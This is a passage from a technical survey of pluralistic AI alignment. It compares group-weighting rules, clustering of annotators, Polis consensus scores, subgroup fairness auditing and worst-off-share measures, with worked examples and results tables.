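The researchers weighted groups by population, equally, or by a rule they call inverse weighting. They tested each rule with four open language models on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, and separately on a subset about health and the environment. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and actual answers, which is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.83 when the two have no answers in common.

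| Model | All questions: population | Equal | Inverse | Health and environment: population | Equal | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 | 0.3275 | 0.3276 | 0.3275 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 | 0.2843 | 0.2808 | 0.2815 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 | 0.2588 | 0.2547 | 0.2553 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 | 0.2461 | 0.2386 | 0.2394 |

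Equal weights did best overall, but on the full set they reduced the error by only 0.5 to 2.9 per cent compared with population weights. The method as a whole reduced the error by 8.4 to 26.4 per cent compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on different communities, so the weighting rule accounts for little of the gain.

Equal and inverse weights gave almost identical results because they are almost the same rule when there are many groups. Inverse weighting makes a group's weight proportional to 1 minus its population share. With three groups of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the weights are 20, 35 and 45 per cent. But the system used about 32 groups per question on average. With 32 groups, a group with 10 per cent of the population gets 2.9 per cent of the weight, and a group with 1 per cent gets 3.2 per cent. The experiment therefore compared $\beta = 1$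 with two rules close to $\beta = 0$, and it did not test the square root.

The researchers suggest that population weights did worse because they put more weight on groups whose predictions were less accurate. The third of groups with the largest weights had errors 13.8 per cent higher than the third with the smallest in low-resource countries, but only 1.8 per cent higher in high-resource countries. The correlations between weight and error were weak, at most 0.14. The researchers measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, so a group whose views really differ from the national average counts as badly predicted. The population weights were also approximate, because the system multiplied the shares for age and gender, religion and other attributes as if these were unrelated.

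Wu and colleagues estimated the distribution of answers in an entire country, and equal group weights happened to do this slightly better than approximate population weights. They did not train a reward model or a policy, and they warn that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule. For a developer who predicts people's preferences with a language model, the result is a reason to check whether the predictions are worse for large groups. If they are, better data on those groups would address the problem directly, without reducing their members' influence.

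## Groups inferred from preference data

The groups considered so far, such as countries, age brackets or client companies, are mostly defined without using the preference data. A developer can instead use an algorithm to sort annotators by their answers, placing people who tend to choose the same responses in the same latent cluster.

### The case for using people's answers

Group labels are often missing or sensitive. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes recruiting Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. The researchers could not balance their sample by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic records, which did not include it. Many people would also rather not tell an annotation platform their religion or immigration status, and data protection law in many countries restricts storing such details.

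Demographic groups can hide disagreement even when everyone's labels are known. Suppose half the people in every age bracket want short answers and half want long ones. A policy of always answering briefly gives the first half a reward of 9 and the second half a reward of 1. Every bracket averages 5, so a max-min rule over age brackets scores the policy 5. Clusters based on people's preferences would have rewards of 9 and 1, and the same rule would score the policy 1. The strongest argument for clustering is that members of a cluster want similar things, so averaging their rewards hides less inequality than averaging within a demographic category.

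The PRISM study suggests that demographic labels still carry some information, since its all-male American panels made weaker choices. How much the labels miss depends on the question.

### A reward model for each cluster

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that annotators belong to hidden subpopulations, each with its own reward function. A single model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns a mixture of these preferences. The paper proves that this model's parameters must differ from the right ones for a subpopulation by at least an amount proportional to $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the subpopulation's share of the feedback. That factor is 0.5 for a subpopulation with half the feedback and 0.9 for one with a tenth. This minimum gap also grows as the subpopulation's preferences become more distinctive.

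They therefore fit several reward models by expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and fitting models to the guesses. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one pretrained reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, the algorithm calculates how probable that person's choices are under each model, and assigns the person to the model with the highest probability.
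3. The algorithm retrains each model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats the assignment and retraining until the results settle.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. One model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The products are 0.34 and 0.18, so the annotator goes entirely into the first model's cluster, even though the evidence is weak.

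Cluster assignments become more reliable as each person supplies more comparisons. Suppose two clusters have opposite tastes, and each member chooses in line with their own cluster 70 per cent of the time. An algorithm given both clusters' tastes in advance would misplace 30 per cent of people after one comparison each, 16 per cent after five and 5 per cent after 15.

Once the clusters stop changing, Chakraborty and colleagues train a single policy for all of them. At each step they estimate the policy's expected reward under each cluster's model, find the lowest, and update the policy to raise it, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Cluster sizes do not affect this step. As explained earlier for max-min over groups, the resulting policy guards against any mix of the clusters among future users.

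Finding the worst-off cluster requires comparing scores from separately trained reward models, and preference comparisons don't fix any model's zero point. If one cluster's expected reward is 2 and another's is 3, adding 2 to every score in the first cluster's model makes the second cluster the worst-off.

### What the experiments found

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. They simulated two groups, a majority that wanted positive reviews and supplied 80 per cent of the preferences, and a minority that wanted short reviews and supplied 20 per cent. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both positive and short, so the two preferences barely conflict.

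A larger test used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The researchers created three pairs of groups with opposing preferences, one pair each for level of expertise, amount of information and style. For each pair, they set the algorithm to find two clusters among 60 simulated users, 30 from each group. It placed every user correctly by the fourth round.

They also measured how well a single reward model predicts each side's choices as one side becomes a minority. On the expertise pair, the model predicted 67 per cent of one side's choices and 70 per cent of the other's when the sides were equal in size. When one side outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

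The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each side's preferences, preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Side B is the minority in the unbalanced data.

| Pair | Max-min: side A | Max-min: side B | Single model, equal sides: A | B | Single model, 10 to 1: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 57.5% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Information | 54.5% | 56.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
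| Style | 57.8% | 55.6% | 55.9% | 52.6% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Max-min training raised side B's win rate 10 to 15 points above that of the single model trained on ten-to-one data. But the max-min policy apparently came from the evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with the single model trained on equal sides. Against that model, side B gained 8 points on expertise and only 2 to 3 points on the other pairs. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller gains could be chance. The clustering task was also easier than it would be with real users, since each simulated user followed one of two written descriptions and the algorithm was given the correct number of clusters.

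Later work found that the method does badly when the worst-off cluster is also small. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with different minority shares and found that the minority needed about 20 per cent of the data before it did nearly as well as the majority. Training the policy on the worst cluster's reward doesn't help much if that reward model is inaccurate. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models before running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

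### Polis and group-informed consensus

Polis is a consultation platform that groups participants by their votes. Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can submit their own. Taiwan's government used it to consult the public on how to regulate Uber, and public bodies in several other countries have used it since.

Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the table of votes has gaps. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, then uses principal component analysis to place everyone on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation in votes as possible. It then uses k-means clustering to divide the people on the map into a given number of groups, each gathered around its own centre. *Opinion Groups*, by the Computational Democracy Project,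 which runs Polis, defines the groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with one another.

Polis ranks statements by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. If $P_g(s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$, and there are $G$ groups, the group-informed consensus score is

$$C(s) = \prod_{g=1}^{G} P_g(s)$$

The equal-weight geometric mean of the same rates is $C(s)^{1/G}$. Taking the same positive root of every score doesn't change their order, so Polis ranks statements exactly as a power mean with $p = 0$ and group-equal weights does. Each group's entry in that mean is the share of its members who agree, an average within the group.

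Suppose a conversation has a cluster of 900 people and another of 100.

| Statement | Agreement, 900 people | Agreement, 100 people | Agreement overall | Product | Equal-weight geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| K | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.46 | 0.67 |

J is far more popular overall, but K has the higher score. Swapping the two clusters' sizes would leave both products unchanged. With size-proportional weights, the geometric means would be 0.87 for J and 0.69 for K, so J would win. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, the help page of a similar tool, tells participants that groups have equal weight regardless of size and presents this as a benefit.

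Group size has a small effect when votes are few. The Computational Democracy Project recommends adding 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the total, so that a group with no votes on a statement gets an estimated agreement rate of one half. This pulls the estimates for small groups further towards one half than those for large groups. If everyone agrees, the estimate is 86 per cent for a group of 5 voters and 99.8 per cent for a group of 500.

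Other consultation tools use different exponents. Remesh, for instance, usually starts from groups that the organisers specify and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate among those groups, which is the max-min rule.

### Rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a language model. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, who submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, 275 remained. Polis found two opinion groups.

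The researchers ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Anthropic's existing list of principles contained 95 distinct ideas, so they kept the highest-ranked statements until they also had 95. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 85 per cent agreement. The same cutoff would be stricter with more groups. With five, a statement would need a geometric mean of 94 per cent to reach it.

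The researchers then merged similar statements, so that an idea wouldn't count more because several people had submitted it, and rewrote each as an instruction. According to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), this left 75 principles. The researchers trained one model on these principles and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's own, using a method in which an AI judges responses against written rules.

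The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and school maths (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Its answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. These tests measure general behaviour, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles.

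Equal weighting of clusters affected which statements were selected, but not how much weight each one had in training. The researchers considered choosing principles during training in proportion to their scores but decided against it, so a statement that barely passed the cutoff entered the list with the same weight as one with near-unanimous support. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

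The project gives limited evidence about equal cluster weights because participants mostly agreed. The median statement had a score of 0.70, and few statements split opinion evenly. The researchers did not report which principles a plain majority vote would have selected. Their chart shows groups of 708 and 386 people, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants they report. If those proportions are about right, each member of the smaller group had about 1.8 times the weight of a member of the larger one.

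### Groups defined by a favourite response

Chakraborty and colleagues' method requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Kim and colleagues who proposed portfolios of policies) work with anonymous comparisons. They group people by the response they rank first and aim for *population-proportional alignment*, in which the policy produces each response about as often as people rank it first.

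Proportional alignment is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare, the power mean at $p = 0$, with size-proportional weights, provided people care only about their favourite response. Suppose 60, 30 and 10 per cent of people favour responses A, B and C, and each group's reward is the probability that the policy gives its favourite. With size-proportional weights, maximising the power mean at $p = 0$ produces the three responses 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, while $p = 1$ always produces A. With equal group weights, $p = 0$ would produce each response a third of the time.

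Pairwise comparisons alone can't determine how many people rank each response first. Suppose half the population ranks three responses J, K, L in that order and the other half ranks them L, K, J. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them K, J, L and the other half L, J, K. But nobody ranks K first in the first population, while half do in the second.

Comparisons do limit the possible shares. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so a group's share can't exceed its favourite's lowest win rate. Write $u_i$ for that lowest win rate. The algorithm gives each response a probability proportional to it:

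$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The three-option example from the discussion of pooling, in which the pooled reward model ranks B top, shows how this works.

| Response | Lowest win rate | Possible share ranking it first | True share | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50–60% | 60% | 54.5% |
| B | 40% | 30–40% | 30% | 36.4% |
| C | 10% | 0–10% | 10% | 9.1% |

The lower ends of the ranges follow because the three shares must add up to 100 per cent. The policy gives every response at least 91 per cent of its proportional share. Its average reward is 4.5, compared with 6 for always producing A and 2.8 for always producing B.

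Kim, Zhang and colleagues define two axioms. One of them, proportionality, requires the policy to give each response a probability of at least $\alpha$ times the share of people who rank it first, where $\alpha$ is positive and equals 1 under perfect proportionality. With $M$ possible responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population. For 20 responses, that limit is 0.1.

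The bounded-manipulation axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under the algorithm, a group with population share $w$ can't raise the probability of its favourite response above $(1+w)/2$, which is 60 per cent for a fifth of the population. This bound is loose, but it is tighter when the group's favourite loses some comparisons badly. Standard RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy has no such bound, because a slight change in the comparisons can switch the policy entirely from one response to another.

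The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. One language-model task used simulated preferences among ten colours, and two used GPT-4.1 to simulate groups that differed in expertise or style. The table compares the method's most proportional setting with standard RLHF for films and with direct preference optimization for the other tasks. Win rates are measured against a random film or the original language model.

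| Task | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: $\alpha$ | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 0.487 | 77.8% | 0 |
| Colours | 61.6% | 0.088 | 85.7% | 0 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.143 | 77.0% | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.501 | 84.8% | 0.379 |

The method improved proportionality a lot on films but substantially lowered the win rate. On colours, it still left at least one group with only 9 per cent of its proportional share. On expertise, its result barely differed from the standard method's, which the researchers attribute to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the outputs. The method also has a setting that gradually moves the policy towards the majority's choice. When the researchers simulated strategic misreporting on films, the manipulating group gained an average of 0.061 under standard RLHF and less than 0.001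 under their method at a moderate setting.

A policy that randomises in this way represents the population across many conversations, but a person who prefers C still gets A or B about nine times out of ten. The method also uses only people's first choices, so it treats someone who finds B almost as good as A the same as someone who prefers A and can't stand B.

### How many clusters

Someone has to choose the number of clusters or a rule for choosing it. In the running example, an algorithm set to find two clusters would probably merge types b and c, since both prefer Y, and X would then win under equal weights.

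Polis chooses the number of groups automatically, from two to five. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) used data from 119 conversations to check how stable that choice is. Polis had reported two groups in about three-quarters of them. Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes for 112 conversations, keeping Polis's range of options. The new number matched Polis's in only 70 conversations, and was higher in 33 and lower in 9. The share with four or five groups rose from 8 to 24 per cent.

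The discrepancy arises because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous result, so the final groups depend on the order of events as well as on the votes. Random starting points mattered much less. Across 180 conversations, six different starts gave identical groups in 97.8 per cent of cases. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated number is better, but could not reproduce the reported groups from the data that Polis exports, and recommends that organisers run their own analysis once voting ends.

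The number of groups can change which statement wins. Suppose statement J has agreement rates of 90 and 55 per cent in two groups, and K has 72 and 70. K wins because the product of its rates is higher, 0.504 to 0.495. If Polis had split the first group into two halves with the same opinions, J would win by 0.446 to 0.363, because the first group's members would supply two of the three rates. A faction that manages to be counted as two groups gains influence in the same way.

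Choosing the number of clusters by human judgement doesn't remove the arbitrariness. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) clusters residents' feedback on the city budget in Austin, Texas. The researchers tried two, three and four clusters and chose three because it gave the clearest picture. The choice had some statistical support, since the three cluster centres stayed stable when they resampled the data, while two clusters gave less precise centres in one year and four were less distinct. But clarity for an analyst doesn't justify giving each cluster a third of the total weight.

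Statistical methods can also estimate the number of clusters, and they may find very small ones. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) applies such a method to a 2011 CBS/New York Times poll of 1,566 Americans and finds eight classes, one with only five members. With equal weight for each class, those five people would share an eighth of the total, so each would have 39 times the average person's weight. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum cluster size, but then has to merge the five people into a larger class whose other members have different preferences.

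### Similar answers and shared identity

The measure of similarity also affects the clusters. Suppose Ana ranks four responses J, K, L, M, Ben ranks them J, M, L, K, and Cal ranks them K, J, L, M. Ana and Ben have the same favourite, so a method based on first choices would group them together. But Ana agrees with Ben on only three of the six pairwise comparisons and with Cal on five, so a method based on all comparisons would group Ana with Cal.

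Polis measures similarity on its two-dimensional map, which may misrepresent some people. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* points out that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and treats finding clusters that represent participants fairly as an open problem. Missing votes make the problem harder. In conversations where participants could add statements freely, Gelauff found that the typical person voted on about 15 per cent of the available statements. Filling the gaps with averages can make people look more alike than they are.

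Polis also counts authors as agreeing with the statements they submit, without asking them. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their opinions of their own statements and found that they would probably have disagreed with 18.5 per cent of the statements with enough data. People may submit a view they oppose to see how others react.

The clusters also depend on which statements are included. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before a conversation opened, and Huang and colleagues started with 21, seven of them taken directly from Anthropic's existing principles. If most statements are about tone, the clusters will reflect preferences about tone, even if the participants disagree much more deeply about religion. A developer who then gives the clusters equal weight on religious questions is using groups that have nothing to do with religion.

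Clusters also lack the standing that Kymlicka's argument for group rights relies on. People who like concise answers don't share institutions or a way of life, and most wouldn't know they belonged to a group. They can't choose a representative or object to how the developer describes them. Clustering can also hide a real community. If 30 members of a tribal nation take part in a survey of 1,000 people and their answers to most questions split them evenly between two large clusters, the nation has no entry of its own in the power mean, even on the one question about its ceremonies where all 30 agree.

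## Protecting many overlapping subgroups at once

The group schemes described so far put each person in exactly one group. A 70-year-old woman from a tribal nation could be grouped by age, sex, nation or latent cluster, but the developer has to pick one. Some researchers doubt that any single partition will reveal who is badly served. They want a policy that works well for every subgroup in a large, overlapping collection, including combinations such as older women from that nation.

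### Fairness gerrymandering

A policy can serve every listed group well on average and still fail some combinations of those groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that gives a positive decision to every black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, half of each race and half of each gender get a positive decision. Checking race and gender separately therefore shows no disparity, although black women and white men never get a positive decision.

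The same thing can happen with rewards. Suppose gender and age divide a population into four types of equal size.

| Type | Reward under D | Reward under E |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Women 45 or over | 2 | 5 |
| Men under 45 | 2 | 5 |
| Men 45 or over | 10 | 5 |

Under policy D, women, men, and both age groups all average 6. A max-min rule over gender alone or age alone therefore ranks D above E, by 6 to 5. A max-min rule over the four combinations of gender and age ranks E above D, by 5 to 2. Lowering the exponent changes nothing, because D gives both genders the same mean. Putting both genders and both age groups on one list doesn't help either, since all four entries are 6.

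### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues want fairness to hold for groups defined by combinations of attributes too. It can't hold for every subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore require it only for a structured class of subgroups, such as those defined by combinations of attribute values or by a cutoff on a weighted sum of attributes.

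A subgroup's violation is its share of the population times the gap between its rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. A classifier passes if no subgroup in the class has a violation above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population may have a rate up to 5 percentage points from the overall rate, and one that makes up 2 per cent may have a rate up to 50 points from it.

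To find an accurate classifier that passes, they set up a game between two algorithms:

1. The learner chooses the classifier with the lowest error plus a penalty for unfairness to particular subgroups.
2. The auditor searches the class for the subgroup with the largest violation, and puts the whole penalty on it.
3. The learner chooses again, using the average of all the penalties so far, and the auditor searches again, treating the learner's past classifiers as one random mixture.
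4. After many rounds, the output is that mixture, so each decision comes from a randomly chosen classifier.

This resembles the method of Ramesh and colleagues, which keeps adding weight to the group with the highest loss. Their method starts from a short list of countries, but the auditor has to find the subgroup that needs more weight.

Kearns and colleagues tested a simple version on data about 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30 per cent for violent crime. The auditor could form subgroups from 18 attributes, mostly about race, and compared how often the classifier wrongly labelled low-crime communities as high-crime. Always predicting low crime gives an error of 30 per cent. The learner's error ranged from 21 per cent with no violation to 12 per cent with a violation of 0.025. A violation of that size would arise if, say, a subgroup's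 low-crime communities made up a quarter of the data and their false-alarm rate was 10 points from the overall rate. The researchers measured all this on the training data, and the subgroups are sets of towns rather than of people. The experiment shows that the search can work and gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost.

### Why the worst-treated subgroup is hard to find

With 18 yes-or-no attributes, a developer can define 262,144 subgroups by choosing which attributes members must have. If each violation is weighted by the subgroup's size, computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. The sample needed to measure every violation to a fixed accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the time needed to check the subgroups one by one doubles with each new attribute.

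Shortcuts such as finding the single attribute that best predicts low rewards and then refining it are unreliable. Under policy D, this search fails at the first step because neither gender nor age alone predicts rewards, although together they predict them perfectly.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is in general about as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats chance when no available rule is perfect. If a subgroup gets positive decisions at an unusual rate, membership in it helps to predict the decisions, and any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a subgroup with an unusual rate. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this learning problem in a reasonable time, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

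Ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data anyway, and the auditor in the crime experiment used linear regression. But an audit that finds no problem does not rule one out, because the search may have missed the affected subgroup.

### Accurate predictions for every subgroup

Multicalibration applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. In every subgroup in the collection, the predicted event should happen to about 70 per cent of the members to whom a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that for any collection of large subgroups there is a predictor that meets this condition and is only slightly more complex than a description of the subgroups.

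For a reward model, the event would be that a person prefers one response to another. Multicalibration would catch the error in Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical, where a model swaps two groups' preferences and still reproduces the population's 50–50 split. But it only makes the estimates accurate for every subgroup, so a developer still has to decide whose reward to raise when subgroups' preferences conflict.

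Multi-group learning requires a single predictor to do nearly as well on each subgroup as the best predictor for that subgroup from a fixed class. Blum and Lykouris achieved this in 2020 for sequential predictions by using each group's predictors only on examples from that group. In 2022, Tosh and Hsu gave simple algorithms that do this with ordinary training data.

This standard can be stricter than max-min. If one group's reward can't exceed 3 but another's could reach 9, rewards of 3 and 4 are optimal under max-min, because the minimum can't go any higher. Multi-group learning also requires the second group's reward to be close to 9. A single predictor can meet so many standards at once because its input shows which subgroups an example belongs to, so it can treat examples from different subgroups differently.

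### Groupwise guarantees from comparisons

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) applies multi-group learning to preference data. The paper considers one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and the developer names the overlapping groups in advance. Each group has a best lottery, which is the set of probabilities over the responses that gives the group its highest average reward. The group's *distortion* is that highest average divided by its average reward under the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well for the group as its best lottery, and a distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80 per cent of that reward.

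The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. Someone who belongs to three groups gets a weighted mixture of the three lotteries, and one comparison from that person updates all three. With $K$ groups there can be $2^K$ patterns of membership, so training a separate lottery for each pattern, though simpler, would leave each with only a small share of the data.

With enough data, the algorithm limits every named group's distortion to

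$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. At $\beta = 2$, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 88 per cent of the time, and the limit is 1.31. At $\beta = 4$ the person does so 98 per cent of the time, and the limit rises to 2.07. More consistent choices weaken the guarantee because they carry less information about how strongly people feel. No algorithm that sees one comparison per person can improve on this limit in the worst case, but the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response.

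The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires few extra comparisons. It is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population, so protecting a group of 1 per cent takes ten times as many comparisons as protecting a group of 10 per cent. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, so searching through all possible combinations is no easier than before.

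The main experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Brodkey and colleagues turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and defined six overlapping groups: everybody, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group. Nash learning looks for a lottery that no other lottery would beat in a vote of the whole population.

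| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries that depend on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing a response at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The worst-served group got about 93 per cent of its best achievable reward with the new method and 78 per cent with Nash learning. On coffee, however, a random choice did almost as well as the new method. In the other study, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated six answers to one question while playing 16 personas. Random choice did badly there partly because two of the answers were factually wrong. The researchers picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the ratings. The study also covered only four coffees, while a chatbot can give a far wider range of responses.

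Much of the gain comes from giving different people different outputs, which avoids part of the conflict that arises under a single shared policy. In the running example, a developer who could give policy X to type a and policy Y to everyone else would produce rewards of 8, 6 and 3, with an average of 6.9. That is better for everyone than a compromise, and nobody has to choose weights. But the developer must know each user's groups during and after training, and some users would rather not disclose them. Many questions also need one answer for everybody. A chatbot that describes a community's private ceremony to outsiders and refuses only when a member asks does not protect the community. On such questions, two groups with opposite wishes can't both come close to their own best outcome, so the developer must again choose weights and an exponent.

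The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. If the available responses are D and E, and the list contains two genders and two age groups, always choosing D would give every listed group its best possible average of 6. Women over 45 would still get 2, so the developer has to think to list combinations of gender and age as well.

### The worst-off share of people

A developer can protect every subgroup above a certain size without listing the subgroups. Let α now stand for a share of the population. A policy's score is the lowest average reward of any subgroup that contains at least that share of the people. This equals the average reward of the worst-off α share, so there is no need to search through the huge number of possible subgroups.

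This is because, among subgroups of exactly that size, the one made up of the worst-off people has the lowest average, since swapping one of them for somebody better off can only raise it. A larger subgroup has to add people who are at least as well off, so its average can't be lower. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, state the result for a model's losses and note that the worst-share average is a standard measure of financial risk called conditional value-at-risk. According to *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Williamson and Menon proposed this average as a notion of fairness in 2019.

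In the running example, the worst-off quarter under X consists of the 10 people of type c and 15 people of type b. Their average is (10 × 2 + 15 × 4)/25 = 3.2.

| Worst-off share | Average under X | Average under Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Y ranks above X when α is below 0.75, and below X when α is higher. At α = 1 the measure is the ordinary average over people, and as α approaches zero it becomes max-min over individuals. Only individual rewards enter the calculation, so merging types b and c would not change the result. However, *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) warns that some measures of unfairness can fall when the same people are divided into subgroups.

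The result depends on having one reward per person. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes the worst tail of individual outcomes from the worst tail of averages. Suppose everyone gets a reward of 2 in a quarter of their conversations and 6 in the rest. The worst quarter of conversations averages 2, but the worst-off quarter of people averages 5, because everyone has the same average over time. A developer who wants to protect people should average over each person's conversations first.

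### Unknown groups and users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is about protecting minorities, such as speakers with an unusual accent, when the developer has no labels that identify them. The researchers noticed that the problem can grow over time, because people whom a system serves badly are more likely to stop using it. They then supply less of the data for the next version, which serves them worse.

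Minimizing average loss can put a group at risk even when all groups start out the same size. Suppose half the users want an output of −1, the other half want +1, and each user's loss is the distance from what they want. Any output between the two gives the same average loss. Once one group becomes slightly larger, giving that group exactly what it wants minimizes the average loss. The smaller group's loss rises, more of its members leave, and the imbalance gets worse. This is a strong objection to weighting groups by their amount of data in a system that developers keep retraining on its own users.

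To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the loss under the worst reweighting of the population within a certain distance of the real one. The distance is the average squared change in people's weights, which all start at 1. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, they allow a distance of up to $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$. That range includes a population made up entirely of that group, so the worst-case loss is at least the group's own loss.

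Their measure is more cautious than the worst-off share. With α at 25 per cent, the permitted distance is 9, which in the running example is just large enough to allow a population made up entirely of type c. X therefore scores 2 and Y scores 3, compared with 3.2 and 4.8 for the worst-off quarter. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses the worst-off share, which also gives a valid limit on the loss of any group at least that large.

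Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on text autocomplete. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, a varying fraction of which were in African-American English, and had 1,000 paid workers retype tweets using the resulting systems. For the minority dialect, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The researchers assigned each worker a dialect regardless of which one the worker spoke. They simulated the growth and decline of the user base from survey answers and didn't observe whether anyone left.

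### Who sets the class of subgroups, or the share

The developer still decides which groups to protect when a large collection of subgroups replaces a single partition. Kearns and colleagues chose 18 protected attributes out of 122 in the crime data, and acknowledged that others, such as gender, arguably belonged on the list. An auditor can find only subgroups that the chosen attributes describe.

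Even with the worst-off share, developers often have to choose which attributes to use when they estimate rewards. In Li and colleagues' method, the developer chooses core attributes, averages the losses of people who match on them, and then finds the worst share of those averages. If gender is the only core attribute, D scores 6 at every α. If age is included too, the worst-off half under D scores 2. Their real-world example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors vary significantly across combinations of age and race in a way that neither attribute shows alone.

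Someone must also choose α, and in the running example 0.7 and 0.8 lead to different policies. Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the size of the smallest group the developer definitely wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5 per cent of the records, so they set α to 5 per cent. Alternatively, the developer can fix the lowest acceptable average and find the smallest share for which the policy meets it. If that average is 5, Y meets it for every subgroup with at least 30 per cent of the people, while X does so only for subgroups with at least 60 per cent. Both methods make the choice easier to explain to the people it affects, but someone still has to decide which group to protect or which minimum to require.

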